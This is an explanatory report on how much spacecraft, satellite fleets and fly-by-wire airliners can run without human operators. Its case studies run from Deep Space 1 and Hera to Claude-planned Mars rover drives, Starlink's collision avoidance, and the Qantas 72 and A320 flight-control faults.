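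The fault had never appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth. By the rule of thumb that applied to the Shuttle's backup software, that many clean runs could not exclude a failure rate of one in 1,000, even if conditions in space had been identical.

JPL credits the Remote Agent with helping to diagnose its own bug by listing possible causes. But the program did not recover on its own, and its telemetry looked healthy apart from the stalled plan. The engineers noticed that the engine was still running, sent commands to get more information, and then stopped the experiment. They had found the cause by late that afternoon.

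The team quickly wrote a correction, but the project's managers refused to send it because it had not been tested enough. The team then spent about ten hours overnight designing and testing a new six-hour experiment to cover the remaining objectives. The managers accepted the small risk that the deadlock would happen again, and the team prepared a procedure in case it did. During this second run, on 21 May, other software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state. The Remote Agent correctly aborted the engine's start-up, but its record of the spacecraft's state was now wrong. The error was harmless, and the experiment met all its objectives.

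The experiment is good evidence that software could plan a probe's work and handle kinds of failure that engineers had chosen in advance. But it ran for only 35 hours in total, with its developers watching around the clock, and people had to deal with the one serious unplanned failure, a deadlock. Before the flight, researchers had used model checking, which systematically explores a program's possible states, on another part of the executive and found several timing errors of the same kind. Freed and colleagues cite a later study that concluded more automated tools would very likely have caught the deadlock too.

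Managers remained wary of such software for years afterwards. Freed and colleagues found this understandable, because the software's decisions were hard to inspect and each mission tended to be the first to use a given program. An airline can build trust in software through long flight tests with pilots ready to take over, but a space probe can't be tested this way.

### Hera steers itself

ESA's plans for Hera show how that caution has eased. ESA's *Self-driving spacecraft set for planetary defence expedition* (2019) describes a plan to operate the probe manually from the ground and test self-steering only after Hera had met its main objectives, when it could take greater risks. By November 2026, when Hera had reached the asteroids Didymos and Dimorphos, ESA had decided to use autonomous navigation from the start of operations there. GMV, which led development of the guidance system, says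 this was several months ahead of schedule. GMV has an interest in praising its own product, but ESA was willing to risk its spacecraft on the system.

Hera's guidance system estimates the spacecraft's position by combining camera images with readings from a laser altimeter and motion sensors, according to ESA's *Virtual flying lessons for Hera asteroid mission*. In December 2026, ESA's *Deep space first* reported that Hera had fired its thrusters to change course with no supervision from the ground, which no European deep-space mission had done before.

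Hera can now manoeuvre without waiting for instructions, but a large team still supports it. Engineers rehearsed the autonomous operations on a replica of the probe for a year and a half, with 50 days of ground tests, before sending the software to Hera in flight (ESA, *Deep space software upgrade for Hera's asteroid visit*). People also navigated Hera to its destination. For the braking manoeuvres in October 2026, ESA planned shifts of around ten specialists from a team of more than 50 (ESA, *Finding Hera's way*, 2026).

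NASA's much earlier DART mission shows what the testing was meant to prevent. In 2005 this spacecraft, unrelated to the later DART probe that struck Dimorphos, tried to approach a satellite without human control. According to NASA's overview of the mishap, ground staff noticed problems with its navigation while the flight still seemed to be going to plan. About 11 hours in, DART detected that it had run out of propellant and began to withdraw. Although people were monitoring it, the spacecraft had collided with the satellite a few minutes earlier, and nobody knew at the time.

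### AI plans a drive on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover followed routes planned by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, a job previously done by people on Earth. Claude analysed orbital images and terrain slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and plotted a path in ten-metre segments, which it then reviewed and revised. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

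JPL announced that the AI had created the route without input from human route planners. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes a larger role for people. JPL's engineers first supplied Claude with data and experience from years of driving rovers. They then ran its commands through a simulation of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, and also reviewed the plans in person. They made only minor changes. At one narrow corridor, for example, the drivers divided the route more finely because ground-level photographs, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly.

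The engineers expect this method to halve the time they spend planning routes, and AI models have improved considerably since those drives. But two drives are too few to measure how often an AI planner would get a rover into trouble. People also corrected both routes first, so neither drive tested what would happen without those corrections. A mistake can strand a rover for good, as happened when Spirit drove into soft sand in 2009.

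JPL, Anthropic and ESA have not reported any serious fault in Perseverance's drives or Hera's change of course. NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* (2026) starts from the premise that a fully autonomous mission must be able to detect faults and compensate for them without human help. The paper is about HelioSwarm, a planned group of nine spacecraft to study the solar wind. In model-based systems engineering, engineers describe a spacecraft in a connected computer model instead of separate documents. This should help them trace how a fault in one part would affect the others, but only for parts and interactions the model includes.

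### Repairing Voyager 1

In November 2023, Voyager 1 stopped sending usable data. NASA (2024) describes a steady radio signal that carried no readable data, and Scientific American (2024) reports that engineers could still send commands and could tell that the probe was operating. They received only a repeating pattern of ones and zeros.

The fault could have been in either the flight data subsystem or the telemetry modulation unit. The flight data subsystem is a computer that packages scientific measurements and data about the probe's health. It passes them to the telemetry modulation unit, which prepares them for the radio transmitter. The engineers thought the fault was more likely in the computer, according to EEJournal. On 1 March 2024 they sent it a command they called a "poke", to prompt it to send back the contents of its memory.

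Two days later, engineers saw a signal from one section of the computer that differed from the rest of the unreadable stream. NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution* explains that the memory readout confirmed that a small part of the computer's memory had become corrupted.

Because nobody could replace the failed memory chip on Voyager 1, the engineers split up the code it had held and fitted the pieces into unused space in the computer's remaining memory. They sent the first piece on 18 April and waited about 45 hours for a reply. Before the end of the month, the spacecraft was again sending readable data about its own condition (NASA, 2024).

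The engineers had time for this because the fault was doing no further harm. The mission lost months of data. The probe's automatic systems kept it running but could not repair the fault. A newer computer might have corrected it automatically, as the Shuttle's upgraded computers did with memory errors in the 1990s. An AI system might also be able to do similar work today, because the repair consisted entirely of reading memory and rewriting code. It would still have to find a fault that no existing procedure covered and redesign the software around it, as the engineers did.

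### How operators lost Mars Global Surveyor

Mars Global Surveyor had been working for ten years when NASA lost it in November 2006. Its operators had to update the antenna settings from time to time, and one of those updates started the trouble. The review board's preliminary report, NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), traces what happened:

1. In September 2005 operators updated an antenna setting on two redundant control systems. They did this at different times and entered the number with slightly different precision. The difference was harmless, but the two copies should have matched.
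2. A later readout of the memory revealed the mismatch. In June 2006 operators sent a correction to the wrong memory address. This switched off the limits on how far the solar panels could turn. It also corrupted the setting that pointed the antenna at Earth in contingency mode, the spacecraft's fallback state after a fault.
3. On 2 November a command to turn the panels away from the Sun, meant to control the temperature, drove one of them against its mechanical stop.
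4. The fault protection software wrongly concluded that the panel's drive had jammed. It switched to a spare controller and put the spacecraft into contingency mode.
5. In its new orientation, one battery was in direct sunlight and overheated. The power software mistook this for overcharging and kept cutting the charge short.
6. The other battery could not carry the full load, and both ran down, probably within 12 hours.

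The spare controller was useless because the original had never failed. The fault response made matters worse by turning a healthy spacecraft into a position that its batteries could not survive. The June command that caused the emergency had also disabled the fallback link to Earth, cutting off the people who might have dealt with the problem.

The operators had one opportunity to act, a routine 13-minute contact on 2 November. It began with numerous alarms, but the data showed the panel turning freely on the spare controller and gave no sign of immediate danger. The operators called in engineers at once, which the board considered the right response. At the next contact, about two hours later, they received no signal.

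Closer monitoring that day might not have helped. Radio science equipment on the ground recorded a signal from the spacecraft hours after the first alarms, but it was too weak for the main receivers, and nobody found the recording until the following week. There was a better chance to catch the error during the five months when the bad data sat harmlessly in memory. A readout had caught the trivial mismatch, so another one after the June correction would probably have caught the serious error. The board found that the operators had followed their procedures, but that the procedures were inadequate to catch such mistakes. It also thought the mission should have reviewed the spacecraft's settings periodically.

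NASA had extended the mission four times and cut its staff and budget. The board found no direct evidence that these cuts caused the loss, but judged that such cuts can increase risk. The operators made the fatal mistake, so this case counts against them when comparing the spacecraft operators have saved with those they have lost. But removing the operators would not have been a simple solution, because somebody or something still had to keep the settings up to date.

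### Lunar Trailblazer's wrong turn

NASA lost another spacecraft in 2025 after the craft's fault protection worsened its problems. Lunar Trailblazer, a small probe meant to map water on the Moon, launched on 26 February and lost contact the next day. The mission cost $72 million, according to NPR (2026), which obtained the review board's findings through a freedom of information request.

NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) describes a sign error in the safe-mode pointing instructions that turned the solar panels directly away from the Sun. Engineers found in tests before launch that a positive command turned the panels clockwise, but the flight software assumed that it turned them anticlockwise. Someone recorded that the two panels rotated in opposite directions, but the project closed the query with a note that the software allowed for this. A full test of the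 panels with the final flight software should have caught the error, but the project never ran one.

The fault protection itself had errors. Its threshold for excess voltage was too low, so it repeatedly responded to a danger that didn't exist. An expert had corrected the figure in a document, but the correction never reached the software. Because of another bug, the response didn't stop the safe mode sequence as intended, so commands from the two conflicted and rebooted the computer. The power supply also kept resetting, which at one point cut off the radio.

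The board's timeline indicates that the flight team discovered the pointing error while it was still in contact with the spacecraft. The board concluded that any one of the problems might have been recoverable "given enough time", but that the combination was not. Safe mode is supposed to give people that time, but in this case it left the spacecraft without power.

The fatal errors were already on board at launch, unlike those on Mars Global Surveyor, so removing the operators would not have prevented the loss. Having more people in the right positions before launch might have prevented it. Cost and schedule pressure had overwhelmed the project's handling of risks, and Lockheed Martin, which built the spacecraft, had left the chief engineer post vacant for two years.

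### The accident at Goldstone

Every probe that signals for help needs an antenna on Earth to receive the signal. NASA's Deep Space Network has 14 large antennas in California, Spain and Australia, which serve more than 40 missions. Requests for antenna time sometimes exceed the supply by as much as 40%, according to a 2023 report by NASA's inspector general that Rabie (2026) cites in *Human Error Caused a $4.1 Million Mishap at NASA's Deep Space Network*. JPL's *Autonomous Remote Agent* lists reducing demand for antenna time as one reason to make probes more independent, since a probe that manages itself needs less contact with Earth.

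The antennas also need looking after. On 16 September 2025, the 70-metre dish at Goldstone, California, badly damaged itself while tracking Juno, a probe at Jupiter. Turning such a dish too far overstretches the cables and pipes inside its base. The Goldstone dish had software and hardware safeguards against this, with a hydraulic system as the last resort.

NASA (2026) published the investigators' account the following June. An earlier, undocumented incident had already broken the hydraulic system, and staff had not tested it adequately for some time. On 15 September an electrical problem caused the control software to misreport how far the antenna had turned, and nobody noticed. The next day the antenna kept stopping at its limits. While trying to find out why, the operators inadvertently bypassed the remaining safeguards, and the antenna turned too far. This damaged its cables and broke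 pipes for the fire-suppression system, flooding the base with more than 750,000 litres of water.

When the operators saw the flooding, they commanded the antenna to its parking position as a precaution. Because it had already passed its limits, the command turned it further and caused more damage. As with the fault protection on Mars Global Surveyor, a standard safety response did harm because it was based on a wrong assessment of the machine's state.

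Both software weaknesses and human error contributed. The control software gave a false reading, and the investigators found gaps in its logic. They also found that the staff had inadequate training and procedures and relied heavily on unwritten knowledge. The culture at Goldstone pushed operators to work as fast as possible, often beyond their usual roles and expertise, which the report called "personal heroics" (quoted in Foust, 2026, *Deep Space Network antenna mishap blamed on poor training and procedures*). Staff became fatigued from long hours and skipped tests that they thought would delay the antenna's return to service.

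The investigators concluded that the accident probably would not have happened if the staff had been more willing to leave the antenna out of service. The operators acted as if they were short of time, but losing one dish for a day or two would have done little harm. NASA says the other 13 antennas have since met all of the network's tracking needs.

NASA estimates the damage at $4.1 million to $4.6 million, enough to make this a Type A mishap, the same category as the Starliner flight. The antenna will stay out of service until about October 2028, though most of that time is for upgrades NASA had already planned to begin in August 2026. Goldstone still needs people to repair and run the dish. The investigators made 20 recommendations, including better training and procedures and rewarding technical rigour over heroics. They did not find the same culture at the network's sites in Spain and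 Australia, where staff keep more consistently to their assigned roles.

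## Satellite fleets run by small teams

More than 50 people support a single probe, Hera, while companies that sell internet access from low Earth orbit have a small staff looking after hundreds or thousands of satellites. These fleets are the best evidence that spacecraft can function with very few operators.

SpaceX's Starlink, the largest fleet, had about 9,600 satellites on 31 March 2026, roughly three-quarters of all active satellites that could manoeuvre, according to the company's prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The fleet had grown by October, when Kenney (2026), in *How Many Starlink Satellites Are In Orbit Today?*, found counts ranging from 10,061 to 11,102.

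### Avoiding collisions

SpaceX (2026) describes how Starlink avoids collisions in a half-yearly report to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the satellites. The process works roughly like this:

1. Satellite operators publish an ephemeris for each satellite, which is a prediction of its path, and estimate how uncertain the prediction is.
2. A US military unit checks these predictions, along with radar tracking of other objects, for close approaches. It does this in eight-hour cycles.
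3. The unit issues a warning, which SpaceX's system passes to the Starlink satellite concerned.
4. If the chance of a collision is greater than 3 in 10 million, the satellite fires its thrusters to change its path. The industry standard is 1 in 10,000.

Starlink satellites made 207,152 of these manoeuvres in the six months to the end of May 2026, or about 1,140 a day. An individual satellite makes one every eight to ten days.

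Starlink satellites made 50,666 collision-avoidance maneuvers in the six months to November 2024, according to Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025). The fleet has since grown and SpaceX has made the trigger more sensitive, so the fourfold increase in maneuvers doesn't mean that orbit is four times as dangerous. In 2023 the threshold for a maneuver was a collision probability of 1 in 100,000, according to *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (2024).

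As *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* (2026) points out, a manoeuvre only lowers the estimated risk of a collision, and that risk can already be tiny. If every encounter had been exactly at SpaceX's threshold for manoeuvring, the 207,152 manoeuvres would have prevented about 0.06 collisions, or one every eight years. Some encounters were riskier, so the real benefit is probably larger, but most of the manoeuvres were not narrow escapes.

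The system failed to reduce the risk as intended 22 times, or about once for every 9,400 manoeuvres. SpaceX gives these causes:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking of the other object | 12 |
| The other object was newly launched, and nobody had screened its path adequately | 5 |
| The other satellite's operator gave an inaccurate prediction or none | 2 |
| The website that distributes warnings was down | 3 |

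SpaceX attributes none of the 22 to a fault in its own satellites. The satellites lacked timely, accurate information about the other object, so spare thrusters would not have helped.

### Holding position and coming down

Starlink satellites have to hold their positions relative to one another, partly because they exchange data by laser. The thin air at their altitude slows them, so they use electric thrusters to compensate. During a solar storm in May 2024, the air became four to six times as dense within hours, according to *CosmicDancePro* (2026).

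*Satellite Drag Analysis During the May 2024 Gannon Geomagnetic Storm* (Parker and Linares, 2024) reports that nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit manoeuvred at once in response to the storm, mainly because of Starlink's automated station-keeping. The manoeuvres made sense for each satellite, but together they made close approaches very difficult or impossible to predict during the storm and for days afterwards.

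Avoidance manoeuvres can have a similar side effect, because a satellite that moves out of the way may come too close to its neighbour. In one case in *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation*, a single piece of debris led to 27 further manoeuvres within Starlink, and the highest number in the study was 41.

SpaceX deliberately brings down old or doubtful satellites, aiming their re-entry at unpopulated areas. In the six months to May 2026, 260 came down, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Controlled-Deorbit Report Discloses Decommissioning of 260 Starlink Satellites Over Six Months* (2026). To avoid leaving a few dead satellites in orbit, SpaceX acts on long-term reliability forecasts and accepts that it will destroy many that would never have failed. It still reported that four failed between March and June 2026 before it could dispose of them properly. One fell out of orbit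 within about three weeks, and SpaceX expected another to take about ten months.

### How many operators?

No reliable public figure exists for the number of people who operate Starlink, and SpaceX's report to the FCC does not include one. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much these operators do. *CosmicDancePro* tracked the satellites' orbits through the 2024 storm but could not establish whether onboard software or operators made the corrections afterwards.

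The best available figure comes from Eutelsat, a smaller competitor. Ian Canning, who runs its network business, told a conference in February 2026 that automation had taken the company from "50-plus operators down to five" (SatNews, 2026). He said government customers had "completely dismissed" the idea that so few people could manage the fleet, although Eutelsat had been doing it for three years. The figure is an executive's remark at an industry event, and five could mean the whole team or one shift. It probably excludes the programmers who maintain the automation.

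### Why so few are enough

Losing one Starlink satellite reduces the fleet by about 0.01%, and others can cover for it. Losing Lunar Trailblazer, by contrast, ended NASA's whole mission. A team may spend a week recovering a probe like Deep Space 1, but SpaceX can usually replace a faulty satellite. The satellites also carry no crew who could be harmed by a failure.

However, a dead satellite can still hit someone else's. Satellites are expendable only if they can get out of the way, or fall out of orbit soon after they fail. Ricker reports in *SpaceX will lower Starlink satellites to reduce collision risk* that after one Starlink satellite exploded and another narrowly missed a Chinese satellite, SpaceX decided to lower thousands of others, partly so that failed ones would come down sooner. Even cheap satellites may need backup systems. In an application to the FCC for new satellites based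 on Starlink's hardware, SpaceX promises redundant propulsion to reduce the risk of stranding them in busy orbits.

Having many similar satellites also saves work. A fault that affects one satellite in a thousand each year would appear about ten times a year in a fleet of Starlink's size, so engineers would soon have several examples to compare, while on a single probe they might see it once or never. When they find the cause, they can send one software correction to every satellite with the same design. Hardware is harder to fix. After the recent failures, SpaceX removed the suspect components from future designs, but satellites already in orbit still have them. It released a software update to reduce the danger in one of the four cases. Similarity also creates a risk, since a common-cause failure could disable all the satellites before engineers had learned from the first few.

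### The work that remains

With routine decisions automated, people spend more of their time writing the software, handling exceptions and making arrangements with other operators. SpaceX coordinated with other operators hundreds of times in the six months to May 2026. For satellites passing through Starlink's orbits, it often agrees that the other operator will be responsible for avoiding a collision until shortly before the closest approach, when Starlink takes over. The operators then don't need to contact each other every time a satellite moves. The Space Review describes a similar change in military space operations, where software now carries out decisions according to rules that people wrote months earlier.

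This works only with operators who cooperate. SpaceX complains that some publish impossible paths for their satellites, and that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither predictions nor contact details. Ten satellites accounted for 13,541 of Starlink's manoeuvres. Five of the ten are Chinese, and another four, which belong to Satellogic, accounted for 5,192 of those manoeuvres. Better arrangements with a few operators might therefore save thousands of manoeuvres, but Starlink can't secure those arrangements by improving its software. *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* (Sayers, 2026) likewise says that SpaceX's proposals for reducing the danger depend on its rivals.

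Operators often coordinate manoeuvres by email, according to D'Amico in *Space Safety and Sustainability*. Such arrangements can break down. In 2019 ESA moved a spacecraft to avoid a Starlink satellite, and SpaceX then reported a bug in its own alert system, according to a GeekWire article cited in *An Orbital House of Cards* (2025). Automating both sides would remove the emails, but *Preventing orbital crises with ethical AI*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that separate automated systems may make uncoordinated manoeuvres. Two satellites that each move to avoid the other could, in principle, still collide.

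### The outage of July 2025

On 24 July 2025, at about 19:13 UTC, Starlink customers around the world lost their internet connections. The outage lasted about two and a half hours. SpaceX had roughly 8,000 satellites in orbit at the time, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX’s Starlink Says Network Restored After Outage* (2025).

Michael Nicolls, the head of Starlink engineering, blamed a "failure of key internal software services that operate the core network" (Daily Maverick, 2025). SpaceX later told its resellers that it had been installing new software on its ground computer clusters. A rare combination of factors during the upgrade overloaded the core network, according to PCMag.

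*Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, reached a similar conclusion from the pattern of the failure. Every region lost service at the same time. If satellites had failed, service would have come and gone from region to region as faulty and healthy ones passed overhead, because a Starlink satellite circles the Earth in 91 to 95 minutes. Some customers' terminals could still reach a ground station through a satellite, but their data got no further.

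ThousandEyes attributed the outage to the control plane, the central software that assigns terminals to satellites and directs traffic through the network. All the satellites depended on this software, so having thousands of them gave no protection when it failed. Any backups the software had did not keep the service running.

The published accounts describe a loss of internet service and do not suggest that SpaceX lost control of its satellites. The failure began during maintenance, so the people who run the fleet were partly responsible. But SpaceX still had to keep upgrading its software, since upgrades are also how it fixes faults. Central control lets a small team correct thousands of satellites at once, but it also means that one bad upgrade can cut off every customer.

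### The case for AI operators

Some people in the space industry want more automation. In the Space.com opinion piece *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, Halliwell (2026) argues that constellations are becoming too large for human operators and asks whether the industry will let AI take over more of the work. The claim in the title is stronger than the one in the article's summary, which is only that AI "will soon be able to help".

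Halliwell was chief technology officer of the satellite operator SES from 2011 to 2019 and is now a partner at NewSpace Capital, a private equity firm that invests only in space technology companies, according to his Space.com profile, *Martin Halliwell*. He knows the work well, but his firm could profit if satellite operators buy more automation.

According to SatNews's summary, speakers at the February 2026 conference similarly argued that people react too slowly to manage crowded orbits and that keeping a human in the loop has become "a liability". For collision avoidance, the number of decisions is a bigger obstacle than reaction speed, since warnings come in eight-hour cycles and often leave time for a person to review them. If an operator spent an hour on each of Starlink's 1,140 daily manoeuvres, SpaceX would need about 140 people working eight-hour shifts every day. It could probably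 afford this but would gain little from having people approve such routine decisions.

The argument about speed is stronger for satellites in very low orbits. Katherine Monson, who runs the space weather company Hale SWx, told the conference that a solar storm can drag one out of orbit within hours. An operator who has to wait for the next contact may be too late. She wants satellites to use very simple logic to start climbing by themselves when conditions worsen. This is a good case for automation, but it doesn't require advanced AI.

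The main argument for keeping human operators is that AI may handle routine work well but still fail when something new happens. Camp (2026) writes in *Space tech* that AI models struggle with unprecedented events, and that a mistake in space can destroy a spacecraft or kill people. She therefore wants AI to do the heavy computation and human experts to make the final decisions. Phillip Cunio, an engineering professor quoted in Durrett's *Autonomy On Orbit*, expects a gradual shift toward autonomy because satellites currently make only limited decisions by themselves and still face significant technical constraints.

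Starlink's record doesn't settle this disagreement. It shows that automation can make hundreds of thousands of decisions with few failures, but those decisions concern a familiar event and use a numerical threshold that people chose beforehand. They are little evidence of how an AI operator would handle an unforeseen fault. Camp's objection is also uncertain, because AI models are improving quickly and a weakness in one generation may be gone in the next.

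NASA's Starling mission uses four small satellites to test whether spacecraft can plan manoeuvres and coordinate without direct control from the ground, partly to find the technology's limits, according to *What is Starling*. A large commercial fleet would be a good place for the next tests. Its owner could risk losing a few satellites by letting AI run them, as long as they stayed clear of others and the AI had no access to the software the whole fleet depends on.

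## Qantas 72 and the 2025 Airbus A320 recall: wrong data in redundant systems

An airline can't accept the loss of an aircraft as a satellite company can accept the loss of a satellite, so airliners carry several sets of sensors and computers, and software constantly compares their data. In 2008 these comparisons failed to catch false data, which put an Airbus into two dives that nobody had commanded. Something similar probably happened to another Airbus in 2025.

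### From sensors to control surfaces

Like the Shuttle, the Airbus A330 is fly-by-wire. Its pilots move a sidestick, and computers work out how far to move each control surface. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes the system in *In-flight upset* (2011), its report on the Qantas accident.

Three air data inertial reference units (air-data units) independently measure how the aircraft is moving through the air, and each sends its readings to all three primary flight computers. One primary computer acts as master and calculates the movement of every control surface. If it develops a fault, another takes over. Each computer has two channels that do the same calculation, using software that different teams wrote from the same specification. If a mismatch between the channels lasts, the computer stops doing the task. Two secondary computers with different hardware and software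 can also move the surfaces.

One of the readings is the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. It is normally about 2° to 3° in cruise. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and rapidly loses lift. The computers prevent this by pushing the nose down when the angle gets too high, and the pilots cannot override them while they do so.

### How the software filters out a bad unit

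The primary computers have three main defences against a faulty air-data unit:

- If a unit marks its own reading as invalid, the computers ignore it.
- They compare each unit's reading with the median, the middle value of the three. If a unit differs from it by too much for more than a second, they reject that unit's data for the rest of the flight.
- For most measurements they use the median in their calculations, so one wild reading has no effect even before they reject the unit.

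This is voting, but on the data going into the computers, where the Shuttle's actuators compared the commands coming out.

Angle of attack needed different treatment because one sensor is on the left of the fuselage and two are on the right. If the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one on the left. On a test flight in December 1991, the computers of an A340, which shares the A330's flight control design, rejected a correct left-hand reading because the other two were wrong.

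Airbus then changed the software to use the average of sensor 1, on the left, and sensor 2, on the right. If either differed too much from the median, the computers would use the last good value for 1.2 seconds before taking a new average. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could go without a current reading during a manoeuvre.

The computers did not compare that first fresh average with the median. This was usually harmless, because after 1.2 seconds a faulty unit had either recovered or been rejected. But false data could get through in one situation:

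1. Unit 1 or unit 2 produces a false reading that lasts less than a second, too short for the computers to reject the unit.
2. The computers hold the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. The same unit is producing another false reading at the moment the 1.2 seconds run out.
4. The computers accept it.

On the Qantas flight, unit 1 gave an angle of attack of 50.6° while unit 2 correctly gave about 2.3°. The average was about 26°, high enough to trigger the stall protection. The software would have switched that protection off for any figure above 30°, so 50.6° by itself would not have triggered it, but averaging it with the correct reading brought the figure below that limit.

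### Two dives on the way to Perth

Qantas flight 72 left Singapore for Perth on 7 October 2008 with 303 passengers and 12 crew. It was cruising at 37,000 feet in clear weather when air-data unit 1 began to produce bursts of false readings. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later and the captain took over. He received warnings that the aircraft was close to a stall and that it was flying too fast. His speed and altitude displays were fluctuating, but the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady, so he flew using those.

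No message indicated a problem with the flight controls. The captain was still uneasy about the information from the aircraft's systems and asked the second officer to call the first officer back from a rest break. Two minutes after the first false readings, while the second officer was making the call, the nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon. The captain pulled back on his sidestick immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. In a second, gentler dive less than three minutes later, the nose dropped to 3.5° below the horizon and the aircraft lost 400 feet.

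The first dive threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 60 passengers were seated with their belts unfastened. At least 110 passengers and nine crew were injured, 12 of them seriously, but nobody died. Within about 16 seconds of the first dive, the second officer had switched on the seat-belt sign and told everyone to sit down and fasten their belts, which probably prevented some injuries in the second dive.

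### What the computers corrected and what the crew corrected

The computers ended each false command themselves. Once the false reading stopped, the software gradually lowered its angle-of-attack figure, and the first nose-down command ended after about 1.8 seconds. The master computer's two channels had also sampled the false data at slightly different times, and the mismatch caused a different computer to take over the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose.

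This switch did not prevent the second dive, because the new master ran the same software and used data from the same faulty unit. During that dive, further faults put the system into a reduced mode without stall protection, which had supplied 4° of the 10° elevator movement in the first dive. The other 6° came from a function that works only above 65% of the speed of sound, so slowing down to land removed that danger too.

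The crew had to do the rest:

- The captain brought the aircraft back to 37,000 feet after each dive, once it responded to him.
- He flew it by hand for the remainder of the flight. The automatic trim, which keeps the aircraft balanced in pitch, had stopped working, so he trimmed it manually.
- He disconnected the automatic thrust in case false data affected the engines.
- The second officer controlled the cabin pressure by hand during the descent, and the crew prepared to brake manually because of a fault in the automatic brakes.
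- They decided to divert to Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport, because people were hurt and the aircraft might dive again. They landed there 50 minutes after the first dive.

The pilots probably did not save the aircraft from crashing in either dive. The false commands were brief, and the aircraft was still more than 36,000 feet up. The ATSB thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have led to anything worse, partly because the software's timing rules prevented such a dive below 500 feet. In Airbus's simulations just above that height, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing. The stronger argument for having pilots on board is that, after the dives, the aircraft was in no condition to choose an airport and land itself.

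The faulty unit kept sending false data until the end of the flight. The crew could have switched off the unit's air data with a button on the overhead panel, but the cockpit messages reported faults only in its motion-sensing part and in the flight computers. The crew followed the on-screen instructions, which did not stop the false air data from reaching the flight computers. New messages then appeared faster than the crew could deal with them.

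The pilots called Qantas's maintenance staff in Sydney by satellite phone. The staff noticed that the fault messages all involved unit 1, but they suggested only switching off one of the flight computers, which had no effect on the warnings. The pilots and ground staff had never seen this fault and were about as poorly equipped as the software to isolate it. Airbus later gave crews a procedure for the fault, then redesigned the software to handle it.

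### How the flaw stayed hidden

Airbus's safety analysts had foreseen that false data might cause a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract. They found that this could happen only if two air-data units failed at the same time, and calculated a probability of less than one in a billion per flight hour. They had considered false spikes from a single unit and concluded that the software could handle them. They knew spikes occurred on many flights, but in their experience any one flight had very few. The unit manufacturer's analysis did not include a failure that produced many spikes.

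The Qantas accident was the only known case in 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s, a rate of about 3.6×10⁻⁸ per hour. This was within the certification limit of 10⁻⁷ for a failure of this severity, but 36 times Airbus's own target of 10⁻⁹. A single event can't establish a rate precisely, but if Airbus had met its target, the chance of one such accident in that many hours would have been less than 3%. Airbus's calculation was probably too optimistic because it left out the sequence of events that occurred.

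The fault inside the unit was also rare, with three known cases in 128 million hours of operation. The unit had probably attached the value of one measurement to the label of another, and it marked the resulting air data as valid. Its self-tests did not check for this error.

One of the other two cases involved the same unit on the same aircraft, in September 2006. Technicians have trouble catching this kind of fault because the unit works normally after a restart. Qantas's records of each unit's history also left out reported faults that did not lead staff to remove it. The ATSB found the airline's fault reporting consistent with normal industry practice, so other airlines could have missed the warning too.

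Investigators never found what triggered the fault. They judged most explanations unlikely, including a software bug and interference from a naval radio station near Learmonth. They could not confirm or rule out that a high-energy particle from space had struck a chip.

### The A320 recall

Airbus suspected radiation again in 2025. On 30 October, JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. The A320 lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) account on the independent search site NTSB Reports (2025).

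The autopilot stayed on and corrected the dive after four or five seconds, and the pilots' main decision was to divert to Tampa. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reports that the dive probably happened as one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) was taking over from another. JetBlue's technicians identified one of these computers as the cause and replaced it, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*.

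Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Fortune (2025) reported that about 6,000 A320-family aircraft might need a fix. Airbus had traced the weakness to one type of ELAC running software version L104. It warned airlines that, in the worst case, the elevators could move sharply enough to overstress the aircraft's structure.

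European and American regulators issued emergency orders the same day. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) required airlines to fix each affected aircraft before it next carried passengers. Most aircraft had to go back to the previous software version, which took about two hours, according to Sky at Night Magazine's *Planes grounded as extreme solar radiation hits essential flight controls*. A smaller group needed hardware changes. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that about 545 American aircraft were affected and that most airlines there had little disruption, though JetBlue initially had to ground many of its aircraft.

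Airbus had developed L104 to reduce the risk of pilots losing control in flight, according to AeroMorning. As with the timing fault that delayed the first Shuttle launch, a change meant to improve the software had introduced a new problem.

The cause of the JetBlue dive is still uncertain. The NTSB says that its investigation is ongoing and that the design of the ELAC software may have contributed. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, also calls an ELAC malfunction only a possible factor. It still bans L104 but lets airlines install newer approved versions as well as the old one.

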